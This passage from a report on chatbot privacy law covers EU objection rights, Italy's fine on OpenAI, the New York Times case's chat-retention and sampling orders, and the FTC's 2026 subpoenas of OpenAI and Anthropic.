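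Users can withdraw consent at any time. They can also object to processing based on legitimate interests, and the company must then stop unless it has compelling grounds that outweigh the user's interests. A tenant in Dublin could object to Google training on the letter. Google would have a better case for continuing to screen the tenant's chats for abuse, because other people's safety may depend on it. Google accepts objections through its Help Centre or a link below Gemini's answers.

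In August 2024, Microsoft announced in *Transparency and Control in Consumer Data Use* that it would not train on consumer data from the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) "until further notice".

Companies also have to tell people what they do with their data. The 2025 ruling that critics have applied to Project Lily requires companies to do this when they collect the data, before they pass any of it to a contractor.

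Google's advice not to type confidential information into Gemini helps inform users, but does not fulfil Google's other obligations. Christakis cites a 2024 report by a taskforce of European privacy regulators, which found that a company cannot use a clause in its terms to make users responsible for what they enter. If someone types in a medical history despite the warning, Google still has to protect it.

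Italy's regulator has taken the strongest action against OpenAI. Constantin reports that it fined the company €15 million, including €9 million for using personal data without a proper legal basis. It also told OpenAI to run a six-month public information campaign on Italian TV and radio. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and said it would appeal.

### The New York Times case

A court order can override a user's deletion. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, and in 2025 they obtained an order requiring the company to keep chats it would otherwise have deleted. The order covered ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team, and API customers without zero data retention, according to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025). ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu were exempt.

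If the tenant had deleted the letter in June 2025, it would have disappeared from the chat history as usual, but OpenAI would have kept a copy in a separate system that only a small legal and security team could open. The company could use that copy only to meet its legal obligations, so the order did not expand what OpenAI could train on.

The publishers wanted the chats as possible evidence of how ChatGPT used their work. OpenAI called the demand an overreach that conflicted with its promises to users, and appealed. Both positions have some merit. A company accused of copying should not be able to delete the evidence on its normal schedule, but the order also preserved the private conversations of a very large number of people who had nothing to do with the dispute.

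OpenAI's duty to keep new chats ended on 26 September 2025. In an update the next month, OpenAI said it would still store limited data from April to September 2025 because the publishers continued to demand it. It was no longer required to keep conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. OpenAI gave no date for deleting the rest.

In a separate order in November 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang required OpenAI to give the publishers a sample of 20 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026. The conversations dated from December 2022 to November 2024, before the months covered by the preserved data. OpenAI had argued that nearly all of them were irrelevant to the case and that handing them over would invade users' privacy.

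Any one chat was unlikely to be in the sample. At ChatGPT's June 2025 rate of use, and assuming ten messages per conversation, users would produce 20 million conversations in under two hours. For users whose chats were included, de-identification had the same limits as it does in training.

Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that in July 2026 the publishers asked the judge to sanction OpenAI for allegedly deleting ChatGPT logs. They also alleged that the company had concealed for two years that it had tools to search its training data and ChatGPT's answers for their articles.

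Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, reports that the main dispute was still undecided in early November. The publishers, who claim rights in 10.8 million works, were waiting for a summary judgment ruling, in which a judge decides issues without a trial. OpenAI argues that using the articles was fair use, an exception in US copyright law. A ruling on that question would not necessarily settle how long OpenAI must keep the chats.

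### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The United States has no general federal privacy law that gives users a right to object to training. California residents can ask companies to disclose, correct or delete their personal information. In other states, users' protection depends largely on state law and on whether the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) considers a company's conduct unfair or deceptive.

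King and colleagues note that the FTC has required three companies to delete both the personal information they had used to train AI and the algorithms themselves. None of them was a large chatbot developer. A similar order against a chatbot provider could force it to withdraw a model, which no individual user's deletion request will do.

In October 2026, the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible consumer protection violations. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the agency wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, Axios reported that the agency had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Anthropic has warned investors that the inquiry could bring significant costs and change how the company designs its models.

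A subpoena gives the FTC access to internal records that neither King's team nor Christakis had, and investigators could use them to check whether the companies delete chats when they say they do. It does not show that either company broke the law.
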